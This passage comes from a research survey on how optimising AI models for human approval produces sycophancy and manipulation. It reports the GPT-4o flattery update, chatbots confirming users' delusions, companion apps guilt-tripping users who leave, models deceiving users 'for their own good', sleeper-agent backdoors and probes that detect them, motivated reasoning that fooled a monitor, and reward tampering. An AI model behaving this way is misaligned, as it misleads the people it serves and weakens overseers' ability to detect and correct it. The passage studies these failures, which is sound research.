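Further experiments separated the causes. Best-of-16 still tripled the word's frequency, from 11% to 33%, when answers containing it were only slightly better, but did not raise it when they were no better. Replacing the reward model with four independent ones that disfavoured the word did not help, because they still selected the better answers, which contained it. The contaminated comparisons could also increase the word's frequency in models that had never had the quirk. It rose from 10% of answers to 21% in one such model and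 from 11% to 15% in another.

An unwanted trait spread in this experiment even though the raters made no mistake and preferred the better answer almost every time. This route differs from the selection of errors described earlier. Better-informed raters would not block it, because information is lost when a judgment is reduced to a single preference.

It also produces an awkward case for definitions of manipulation. If propaganda spread because it happened to appear in good answers, it would not count as manipulation on the view of Pepp and her co-authors, even if it swayed just as many readers, because its power to sway them would not explain why it was there. The word "tampering" is misleading for a similar reason. It suggests that a model interferes with its training for some purpose, but these models did not need a purpose to do so.

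Hahm and colleagues created the link between quality and bias themselves, and they say it is an open question whether such links arise in ordinary training. Some probably do, though more likely for a confident tone than for something as unusual as praise of Tesla. If a model's correct answers tend to sound more confident than its wrong ones, raters who care only about correctness will still teach the reward model to favour confidence, and training will then make the wrong answers sound confident too.

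## Observations of deployed chatbots and recommender systems

The experiments on user approval trained small models, mostly on the reactions of simulated users. Companies also train chatbots on feedback from real users and occasionally publish accounts of what happened. These accounts show how a finished product behaved with people who had their own reasons for using it. They are much weaker evidence about causes, because a company usually changes several things at once and seldom trains a second version without the feedback for comparison.

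### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered its users. OpenAI later acknowledged that the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

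OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, it blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and said the update was meant to improve the model's default personality and make it feel more intuitive. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, discussed the training.

According to the second account, OpenAI's reinforcement learning adds up several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and introduced fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

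It is unclear from the two accounts how new OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. The first describes the ratings as an ordinary part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second describes the reward signal based on them as an addition. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way. Neither account states how heavily the new signal was weighted.

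OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. An example with invented numbers shows how such changes could still favour flattery in combination. Suppose a flattering reply initially scores 0.2 points below a plain one, and each of three changes moves the difference by 0.1 in favour of flattery. The flattering reply still scores 0.1 below the plain one after any single change, but 0.1 above it after all three. Under the ideal solution to RLHF with a penalty strength of 0.1, the combined shift of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by about 20.

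### Tests that measured approval again

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the test partly measured the same approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to get.

OpenAI's release tests did not include one for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some of the expert testers, who chat with each new model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

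These facts come from OpenAI itself, but there is little reason to doubt them because most are embarrassing to the company. The cause is much less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift. It also said that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery disappeared.

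Later retellings often dropped OpenAI's caution about the cause. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, says that OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to overtraining on thumbs reactions. But OpenAI's second account names the thumbs signal as one example among several changes.

The episode fits the claim about unintended manipulation fairly well. OpenAI said it did not intend the model to fuel anger or urge impulsive acts, and nothing in either account suggests that the model planned to. But the company did want a more appealing personality, and tuning a chatbot to be supportive may produce flattery directly, even without training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Releasing the update despite the testers' doubts is closer to the recklessness in Marcia Baron's definition than an unforeseeable accident would be. Still, a company that runs several kinds of tests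 and misreads them is not plainly reckless.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Chatbots already flattered users before the April update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers. A 2025 preprint with the same title specifies that they used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. They looked for what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image rather than a factual claim. For example, a model that tells a remorseful user "You did what's right for you" flatters him even though it contradicts him.

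The researchers found that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers took 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. In one case, reported by The Decoder, someone asked whether it had been all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

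The size of the gap depends partly on how the researchers counted. People endorsed none of the 2,000 posters because the researchers had selected only posts where people judged the poster to be in the wrong. For the other two sets of questions, the researchers counted only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action. A typical model gave such a reply to 885 of 3,027 general requests for advice and to 1,432 of 6,560 statements about lying, forgery and other harmful acts. It endorsed the act in 47% of those 1,432 replies. The preprint reports the same pattern under other ways of counting, so the models probably do favour the user, though the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

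### Whether people prefer the worse advice

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as the author of one of four Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people talked with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. The researchers had instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The first version endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots do.

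People who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends. When the conflicts were real, they rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right, and about half a point lower on willingness to repair the relationship. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants who had received sycophantic replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

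Participants also rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher than that of the critical replies. They trusted the sycophantic model more and said they would be more likely to use it again. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to the preprint, such descriptions were about as common for the critical version, so participants evidently didn't notice that one chatbot was designed to side with them. This resembles the covertness that some definitions of manipulation require.

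These results don't establish whether people preferred advice that served them worse. In the imagined conflicts, participants preferred a reply that contradicted the community's verdict, but they were judging somebody else's quarrel and had nothing to lose. In the live experiment the stakes were real, but nobody had established who was at fault. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may well have been right not to apologize. The study also measured their intentions shortly after the chat, not what happened to the friendship.

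The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, because readers tended to take neutral replies as agreement. The alternative to the flattering chatbot was one instructed to find the user's behaviour morally unacceptable, so part of the preference for sycophancy may be a dislike of being condemned. The experiments don't show whether a tactful reply that first acknowledged the user's feelings and then raised the other person's side would have scored as well as the flattering one, or better.

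For training, which replies people rate higher matters more than why. If a company trained a reward model on ratings like these for similar pairs of replies, the model would learn to favour taking the user's side. Cheng and colleagues think optimization for immediate satisfaction "has likely already shifted" models towards appeasement. This is a reasonable inference from the ratings, but none of their experiments trained a model.

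### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

The participants in those experiments knew they were in a study. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined ordinary use, analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Its lead author, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, had also led the 2023 study of sycophancy in commercial assistants.

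The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could disempower someone. A small Claude model first removed conversations where disempowerment is rarely an issue, such as most coding help. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest on a four-level scale. The researchers read only summaries of groups of conversations, not the conversations themselves.

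| Potential for | What a severe case looks like | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the chatbot | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

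These rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study and are averages over all topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software development. Sharma and colleagues point out that, at the measured rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

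The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's in more than 95% of the cases used to check it. This is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, since a mild case rated as moderate still counts as agreement. The rates are therefore best read as orders of magnitude.

Claude most often distorted reality by validating what users already believed, and it rarely invented things outright. Some users described ordinary events, such as technical glitches or a colleague's remark, as signs of organized surveillance, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The users then added further suspicions, which Claude also confirmed. In other conversations, Claude told users what their partners were secretly thinking, or wrote romantic messages that the users sent word for word.

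Anthropic emphasizes that the users were not "passively manipulated", because they asked for these replies and accepted them with little resistance. That is relevant to blame, but it doesn't settle whether the replies were manipulative. The woman in the bakery example also asked for an opinion. When someone asks "am I crazy?", the right answer might be that he should talk to a doctor, and a chatbot that has learned to say "CONFIRMED" has taken advantage of his wish to hear it. The conversations can't show whether Claude learned this from approval.

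### Ratings at the time and after acting

Sharma and colleagues also examined a second sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. This was true for all three kinds of disempowerment potential and consistent across topics.

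The researchers also looked for signs that the potential distortions had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message that Claude had written. In the main sample, they found signs that reality distortion had occurred in 0.048% of conversations and action distortion in 0.018%. Among the rated conversations, those with signs that action or value judgment distortion had occurred had a much lower share of thumbs up than average, while those with signs that reality distortion had occurred still had a higher share than average.

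The study compared ratings from different conversations and did not follow the same people over time, so its data don't quite show that people like such advice at first and turn against it once they have followed it. The drop in ratings also results partly from the method. One of the main signs of real action distortion was an expression of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and a user who has just typed that is unlikely to press thumbs up. The study would not count a user who regretted a message but never told Claude.

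The reality distortion result is more informative. Most of these users expressed continued belief and kept approving. Evaluator influence would produce this pattern, but many of these users probably already had the suspicion and enjoyed having it confirmed, which would be error exploitation. Distinguishing the two would require knowing what users believed before they used the chatbot, but the researchers saw each conversation in isolation.

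If users rated such conversations highly because of the troubling replies, a reward based on thumbs ratings would favour those conversations on average. But users might have had other reasons, such as gratitude for a patient answer when they were in distress. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ratings of other replies Claude could have given in the same conversations.

A separate test came closer to measuring the effect of training. It used 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each prompt 32 times, and a reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers picked the best reply. Picking the best of up to 32 replies did not change the share of disempowering replies much.

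This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that every reward based on human preferences pushes a model towards disempowering replies. The reward model did not strongly favor these replies, although raw thumbs ratings would suggest a strong preference for them. But it also would not have stopped a model that already gave such replies from continuing to do so. The result is limited because the prompts were unrepresentative, the automatic grader was noisy, and selection among 32 samples can miss a flaw that appears only under stronger optimization. Still, it is consistent with the reasons for thinking that user feedback is riskier than judgments collected under a developer's guidelines.

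Among the rated conversations, the share with disempowerment potential rose during 2025, most sharply around June. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models in May, but the rise was gradual. It also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talked about can't explain all of it. Users disclosed more vulnerability over the same period. They may have grown more comfortable confiding in a chatbot, or the people who rate conversations may have changed. Anthropic says sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, which makes it even harder to attribute the rise to training.

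### Engagement ranking on Twitter

Recommender systems optimized for human responses on a large scale years before chatbots did. A social media feed typically ranks posts by predicted engagement, meaning the clicks, replies, likes and shares each post is likely to get from a particular user. This prediction plays the same role as a reward model's score, and the system learns from the behavior of the same people it serves.

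Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter's ranking in early 2023. They could compare the engagement ranking with a natural alternative, showing the newest posts first, which researchers studying chatbots usually can't do. For each participant, they collected the top tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm and the tweets that would have been at the top in chronological order, then asked the participant about both sets.

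Twitter's algorithm showed people more tweets that expressed anger or attacked the other political side than the chronological feed did. About six in ten of the political tweets it selected expressed anger, compared with about half of those in the chronological feed. Participants said that the selected political tweets made them feel worse about their opponents. When asked which tweets they wanted to see, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its political ones.

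On Twitter, engagement matched what people said they wanted reasonably well for most content but poorly for politics, where people can end up replying to an infuriating tweet they would rather not have seen. This could happen without anyone at the company wanting to make users angrier.

The audit supports the claim about selection better than the claim about lasting influence. It compared what two rankings showed people at one moment and how they felt about it, but did not test whether months of angry tweets changed anyone's politics. Stated preferences are also an imperfect measure of quality, because people may say they dislike quarrels only because it sounds better, or may want to avoid posts that would do them good. A simulated feed ranked by stated preferences contained less anger and hostility, but possibly also more of what users already agreed with.

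A recommender can only choose among posts that other people have written, so the supply of infuriating tweets limits what a feed can show. A chatbot has no such limit because it writes its own replies, and it can tailor them to one reader, so the Twitter result may understate what similar optimization could do in conversation. The result may also overstate the effect, because users ask chatbots, but not feeds, for advice and hold chatbots to a higher standard of accuracy.

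### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Manipulation is more open in some companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, and it is much harder to assume that nobody intended it. The makers of these apps usually earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps replied to 1,200 messages in which a user said goodbye. Roughly four in ten replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, such as making them feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss.

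In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, manipulative farewells produced up to 14 times as much further engagement as ordinary ones. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. The more coercive farewells also made people say they were more likely to quit the app or complain about it. Optimizing an app for the length of a single session would still produce these farewells, but optimizing for customer retention after a month might not.

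Such replies count as manipulation on almost any definition, but they are poor evidence for manipulation that nobody intended. The companies profit from longer sessions, and one of them could have instructed its chatbot to be reluctant to say goodbye, trained it on session length without asking what lengthened sessions, or chosen a clingy personality because customers liked it in a trial. Even without any of these choices, a model that plays a lonely lover may have picked up guilt trips from romantic fiction. An outside observer could not tell these four explanations apart. One app, designed for mental wellbeing, used no such tactics in the sample, so building a companion on a language model does not inevitably produce them, which is a reason to look at the companies' choices first.

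### Other possible sources of sycophancy

The same difficulty affects the better-documented cases in a milder form. Some sycophancy may come from pretraining text, and the 2022 tests by Perez and colleagues found it in models that had received no RLHF. Developers then add example answers in a warm, supportive tone and instructions to be encouraging. Each of these can make models agree with users, and modern training combines them with human feedback in proportions that companies rarely disclose.

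All 11 models in the study by Cheng and colleagues tended to side with the user, but this doesn't show why. Their developers all train on some form of human preference, but they also all train on text from the internet, and some train on answers written by other companies' models. Any of these could have produced the tendency. The GPT-4o update is more useful evidence because the versions from just before and just after it can be compared, but it introduced the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal alongside other changes.

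Comparisons between different companies' chatbots are hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues note that different models attract different people, so a chatbot with many troubled conversations may have been trained badly, or troubled people may prefer it. Ratings are also hard to interpret, because the minority of users who click thumbs up or thumbs down may be unusually pleased or angry.

A company could settle much of this question by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether the reward includes users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then randomly assigning users to one or the other. It would have to measure something besides approval, such as whether the advice was sound or what users thought of it a month later. Companies already run A/B tests on new models, so they would mainly need to do a second training run and be willing to publish the results.

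Outside researchers can rely on the analyses that companies choose to publish or use public collections of conversations, which lean towards casual use, as Anthropic wrote when it described a pilot programme to give them more access. In the pilot, three outside institutions designed and ran their own studies of how people use Claude, with the same privacy-preserving tool that Anthropic's staff use. This kind of access lets researchers investigate their own questions about what a chatbot told people. To find out why the chatbot said those things, they would also need the reward signals and alternative versions of the model, including versions the company chose not to train.

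## Evidence on whether trained models intend to mislead

To explain why a chatbot flattered someone, researchers may also need to know whether it was trying to mislead that person. Answering this may not require a theory of machine consciousness, though many avoid the question because it seems to. Courts decide what defendants intended without direct access to their thoughts, and some computer scientists similarly define intent by the reasons that explain an action.

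### Intent as the reason for an action

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that someone intends an effect of their action if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to that effect. Applying this test requires knowing only what an agent believes its actions will cause and how much it values each outcome.

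The simple test fails when someone has two reasons to act and either would be enough. In one of the paper's examples, Louis plants a bomb that will kill both Rufus and Sibella, and either death alone would make it worthwhile for him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so the simple test implies that he intends neither death. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of effects that would leave him no reason to act if they were all going to happen anyway. Here that set contains both deaths, so he intends both.

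Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this work. In their basic version, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good:

value of the action taken ≤ value of the alternative with the outcome guaranteed

For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because doing nothing would be just as good if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if something else were about to destroy it.

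Ward and colleagues also fix a problem in the earlier definition, which counts an outcome as intended only if it is the best one possible. Suppose a recommender system scores highest when a user falls asleep with the app running, which the system can't cause. The earlier definition implies that the system intends the user to watch only in that case. Under the new definition, an agent can intend only what it believes it can affect.

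Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, uses criminal law to define intent instead. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action can cause the result, and aims at it. The result need not be likely, so an assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss still intends to kill.

Ashton lets a court infer that an agent aimed at a result if the agent could foresee that an available alternative was less likely to cause it. This reflects how courts reason about someone who points a loaded gun at a person's head and fires. Taken literally, though, it means that a commuter directly intends a car crash, since she knows that staying at home would make one less likely.

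The law has a separate category, oblique intent, for side effects that someone knows are practically certain. A man who puts a bomb on a plane for the insurance money may not care whether the passengers die, but he knows they will if it explodes. English courts can treat that knowledge as enough for murder. He doesn't intend the deaths under the definition used by Ward and colleagues. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), a companion paper, adds the category to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's framework.

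### A flattering reply under the test

In the earlier example, a woman's bakery plan counts the income from one contract twice. Suppose the chatbot slightly prefers to be accurate when nothing else is at stake, but praises the plan instead of correcting the mistake. The test examines what the chatbot would have done if some effect of the praise had been guaranteed whichever response it gave.

| Why the chatbot praises the plan | Reply if a high rating is certain | Reply if she will trust her figures anyway | What it intends |
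|---|---|---|---|
| It wants a high rating, which depends only on whether she trusts her figures | Correction | Correction | The rating and her false belief |
| It wants a high rating, which depends only on whether she enjoys the reply | Correction | Praise | The rating |
| It praises plans out of habit | Praise | Praise | Neither |

In the first case, the chatbot intends the false belief because it is a means to the rating, and an agent intends the means to its goals. In the second case, the false belief is a side effect. If the chatbot knows that praise is practically certain to leave her with a false belief, it intends that belief obliquely under Ashton's definition, but does not intend it under the definition Ward and colleagues use. In the third case, nothing about her reaction explains the reply.

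The reply could be word for word the same in all three cases. Wanting a high rating isn't a sign of deceit either, since it could also lead a chatbot to give excellent advice. Whether the chatbot is being deceptive depends mainly on whether it would still praise the plan if the woman were going to trust her figures anyway.

### Trying the test on language models

Ward and colleagues tried their test on GPT-4 by adding sentences to its prompts. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 advised him to chew the aspirin. Under their test, this change in advice is evidence that GPT-4 had intended him to get help.

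In another example, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints about long yellow fruit and stopped once the user mentioned a banana, but it kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead. These are single exchanges chosen as demonstrations, so they show how the test works but not how often GPT-4 would pass it.

In one example from Ward and colleagues, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have revealed what the instructions were for or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. A naive reading of their test would instead imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped helping once the user already knew how.

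A test for flattery could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a researcher told a chatbot that the user would give it top marks whatever it wrote, and the chatbot became franker. The cause might be that approval no longer depended on flattery, that the sentence sounded like part of an experiment, or that any mention of marks made the chatbot more careful. The researcher would need comparison sentences, such as one saying that the user will rate strictly, and many repetitions, since language models often change their answers when a prompt changes slightly.

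The behavioural version of the test is also very broad. It can attribute intent to any system that changes what it does when an outcome is certain, including a thermostat in a room that is already warm. Ward and colleagues accept this, but argue that attributing intent is more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent. They prove that the behavioural test agrees with the definition based on beliefs and values if the system would choose the best policy under every change to its situation, and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. They think GPT-4 comes close enough to meeting these conditions for the test to be useful, but acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models meet them.

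### The trained model and the training process

A behavioural test of intention can give different results for a fixed model and for the process that trained it. Ward and colleagues illustrate the case of fixed models with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During one agent's training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and still ran to the end. Training had rewarded the agent for getting coins, but getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course to get them, so by the same test it intended to get them.

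A chatbot that flatters everyone, including people who say they dislike flattery, resembles the first agent. Flattery won approval in training, but the chatbot doesn't adapt when it stops working. The training process adapts to what raters reward, so under the behavioural test the process as a whole would count as intending to win approval. It probably would not under Ashton's definition, which requires foresight.

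Developers usually train chatbots with "model-free" reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm does not predict the consequences of each action. Ashton notes that such methods still plan implicitly, because expected rewards carry information about which future states are desirable. A language model may also have learned a good deal about readers from ordinary text before it was trained on approval. So using a model-free algorithm does not prove that the finished model lacks foresight.

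The therapy chatbots in the experiments by Williams and colleagues are harder to classify. They encouraged harmful plans when a user seemed likely to reward encouragement and gave sound advice otherwise, much as the second CoinRun agent followed the coin. But they could have simply learned to encourage users who show signs of dependence, without representing anyone's approval. A researcher could test this by describing to the chatbot a dependent user who always gives encouragement a thumbs down. A model that seeks approval should stop encouraging that user, while one that responds only to signs of dependence should continue.

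### A probe that worked on a backdoored model

Researchers can also look inside a model, which Ashton considers a great advantage over judging human defendants. Wen and colleagues used a probe, a small program that reads a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute while it processes text). Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues had developed the method on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt.

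The original probe needed only two examples. In both, a person asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI, and it answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting one example's activations from the other's gives a direction, and the probe scores a new output by how far its activations lie along that direction. On the sleeper agent's programs, the probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen bad output higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would achieve 50%.

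Wen and colleagues replaced the simple subtraction with a small neural network, tried many settings and kept the best result. Their version also worked well on the sleeper agent, but on their own RLHF-trained model it was "not much better than random guessing". They concluded that a method for detecting deliberately induced deception may not detect the kind that arises from ordinary training.

That conclusion about detection is sound, but the result is much weaker evidence about intent. The model may have had no internal sign of deceit to find. It may have written wrong programs the same way it wrote right ones, by producing the kind of code that had passed easy tests.

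The probe may also have detected the sleeper agent's switch between two kinds of behaviour, which the trigger causes, rather than deceit itself. Wen's model had no trigger. If it had been trying to sound convincing in every output, right or wrong, a probe that separates right outputs from wrong ones would have found no difference in that aim, so the test could have missed a thoroughly manipulative model.

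The model is also a disputed example, since faults in its training setup may have left it guessing on many tasks, with no correct answer to conceal. The probe gives slight evidence against hidden deceit in this one model, but it can't establish that other models trained on approval have no intent to mislead.

### Sycophancy inside the model

Other studies look for sycophancy itself. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, examined reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, in cases where a user had suggested a wrong answer. At the end of each sentence of reasoning, a probe tried to predict

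log(P(correct answer) / P(user's wrong answer))

from the model's activations. The value is positive when the model leans towards the correct answer and negative when it leans towards the user's. For the best-predicted model, which has 8 billion parameters, the probe explained 74% of the variation in this value. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion, it explained 48%. A simpler method, checking whether a sentence contained the word "user", was close to chance at predicting sycophancy.

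Duszenko suggests that the models were probably suppressing their representation of the correct answer. The measurement doesn't show this. A model computes its answer probabilities from its activations, so we would expect them to contain information about which answer it was likely to give. And a model could suppress a correct answer because it has learned to defer to users, without aiming to give them a false belief.

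Evidence that sycophancy and lying use the same model components would link sycophancy to deceit more directly. In 2026, Pandey reported attention heads, components that carry information between parts of a text, that seemed to play a role in both. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) disputes this interpretation. Pandey found the heads by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones, so they probably respond to whether a statement is true rather than to a user expressing an opinion.

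Most of this work is also limited because it examines only finished models, as *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) points out. To find out where sycophancy comes from, that study extracts a "sycophancy direction" at each stage of training and measures how strongly each training dataset expresses it. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) says researchers still don't understand well how the later stages of training change a model's internals to produce sycophancy.

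### What models write about their reasons

Reasoning written in plain language seems easier to use as evidence. Williams and colleagues took a therapy chatbot trained with 10% gameable users and let it reason privately before replying. They compared its reasoning about two versions of the same user, one with traits that suggested gullibility and one without.

The model's reasoning almost never led it to reconsider a harmful reply. The model nearly always justified the reply as for the user's own good, even in cases the researchers had designed to make this as difficult as possible, and it sometimes misread the user's situation to do so. Its reasoning quite often included a willingness to manipulate or deceive the user for their supposed benefit, and in rare cases a harmful motive with no such justification. The researchers described these patterns from examples and did not report how often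 each occurred.

They call the main pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning". In people, motivated reasoning means arguing towards a conclusion one already favours, as when someone who wants an expensive car convinces himself that it will save him money on repairs. Reinforcement learning had made certain replies likely, and the chatbot's written reasoning then gave arguments for them.

If the written reasoning guided the replies, its manipulative passages would be good evidence of intent, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. But it may not have, because they trained the model without any written reasoning, so the rewards acted only on its replies. When they later asked it to reason first, it was already disposed to encourage certain users. A language model can easily produce reasons that fit such a disposition, since human writing is full of people who excuse bad advice by saying it is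 for someone's own good.

The same doubt applies to the openly manipulative passages. They might reveal an aim that doesn't show in the other passages, or the model might have written them because a scheming assistant is a familiar character in fiction. The model was also able to identify the user's traits as the reason for treating him differently, although nobody had trained it to explain this. That could be a kind of self-knowledge, but the traits were in its prompt, so a reader with the same prompt could have made the connection. A better check would be to replace the model's reasoning with an argument for caution and see whether its reply changed.

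Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied motivated reasoning in a setting closer to how companies train reasoning models, with written reasoning present throughout training. They rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for one kind of behaviour, such as recommending a larger payoff later over a smaller one now, and then instructed it to do the opposite. As training went on, the model followed these instructions less and increasingly argued that it was complying with them. In another version, a model trained to comply with harmful requests reasoned that a racist essay would anger people and so help combat racism. Such arguments sometimes misled a small monitoring model, although the training had not involved a monitor.

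A language model scored how motivated the reasoning was, from 1 to 5. One of the researchers independently scored 50 examples, matching the model's score exactly in 27 and coming within one point in 46. The main prompts may have encouraged the pattern, because in most settings they asked the trained model for its preferred answer before it considered the instructions. With more direct instructions, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly.

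These results weaken the case for treating motivated reasoning as a sign of deceit. It appeared even when the trained preference was as harmless as waiting for a larger payoff, and when the model had no user to exploit. A conflict between the behaviour rewarded in training and the prompt's instructions was enough to produce it. Howe and Carroll also distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, which misreports how a model reached its answer. A model could record its reasoning accurately and still mislead a reader, because the reasoning was biased towards a conclusion from the start.

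### From feedback gaming to deliberate deception

Even if a model at first flatters people from habit, further training could give it the aim of winning approval, as the two CoinRun agents suggest. An agent could succeed by running to the right when the coin was always at the right end, but an agent that faced coins in many places did better by tracking the coin. Similarly, a chatbot can score well by praising everyone if all its users like praise. If some users reward praise, others sympathy and others a confident falsehood, a model that infers what each person wants to hear may score better than one with a fixed habit. By the tests of intent, such a model would come closer to seeking approval, and in some conversations it would create a false belief as a means of getting that approval.

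This is an argument from analogy, and the evidence for it from language models is limited. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one part of a setting consistently spread to other parts, and often to quite different settings. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had found in 2024 that models trained to exploit some badly specified rewards went on to exploit others. Feedback gaming can therefore spread beyond the situations where a model learned it. But a general habit of telling people what they want to hear would spread the same way, so neither result shows that the models had begun to plan deception.

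In an earlier experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tried to produce something closer to deliberate deception. They trained models on a sequence of tasks with flawed rewards, beginning with mild failures such as sycophancy, to see whether the models would go on to tamper with their own reward. Williams and colleagues describe the sequence as carefully designed for this purpose and say the serious behaviour appeared only very rarely. Wen and colleagues add that the models had hidden reasoning to help them exploit the rewards. The experiment is evidence that such a progression can happen under favourable conditions, but it doesn't show that it would happen in a chatbot trained on ordinary ratings. Tampering with a reward is also different from deceiving a user.

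A more direct study would save copies of a model at intervals during training on approval and give each one the test that Ward and colleagues propose. If early copies flattered users whose approval was already certain and later copies did not, the flattery would have changed from a habit into a means of winning approval. Testing for an intention to deceive would also require a comparison with users who would hold the false belief whatever the model told them.

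## Experiments that change the feedback or the optimization

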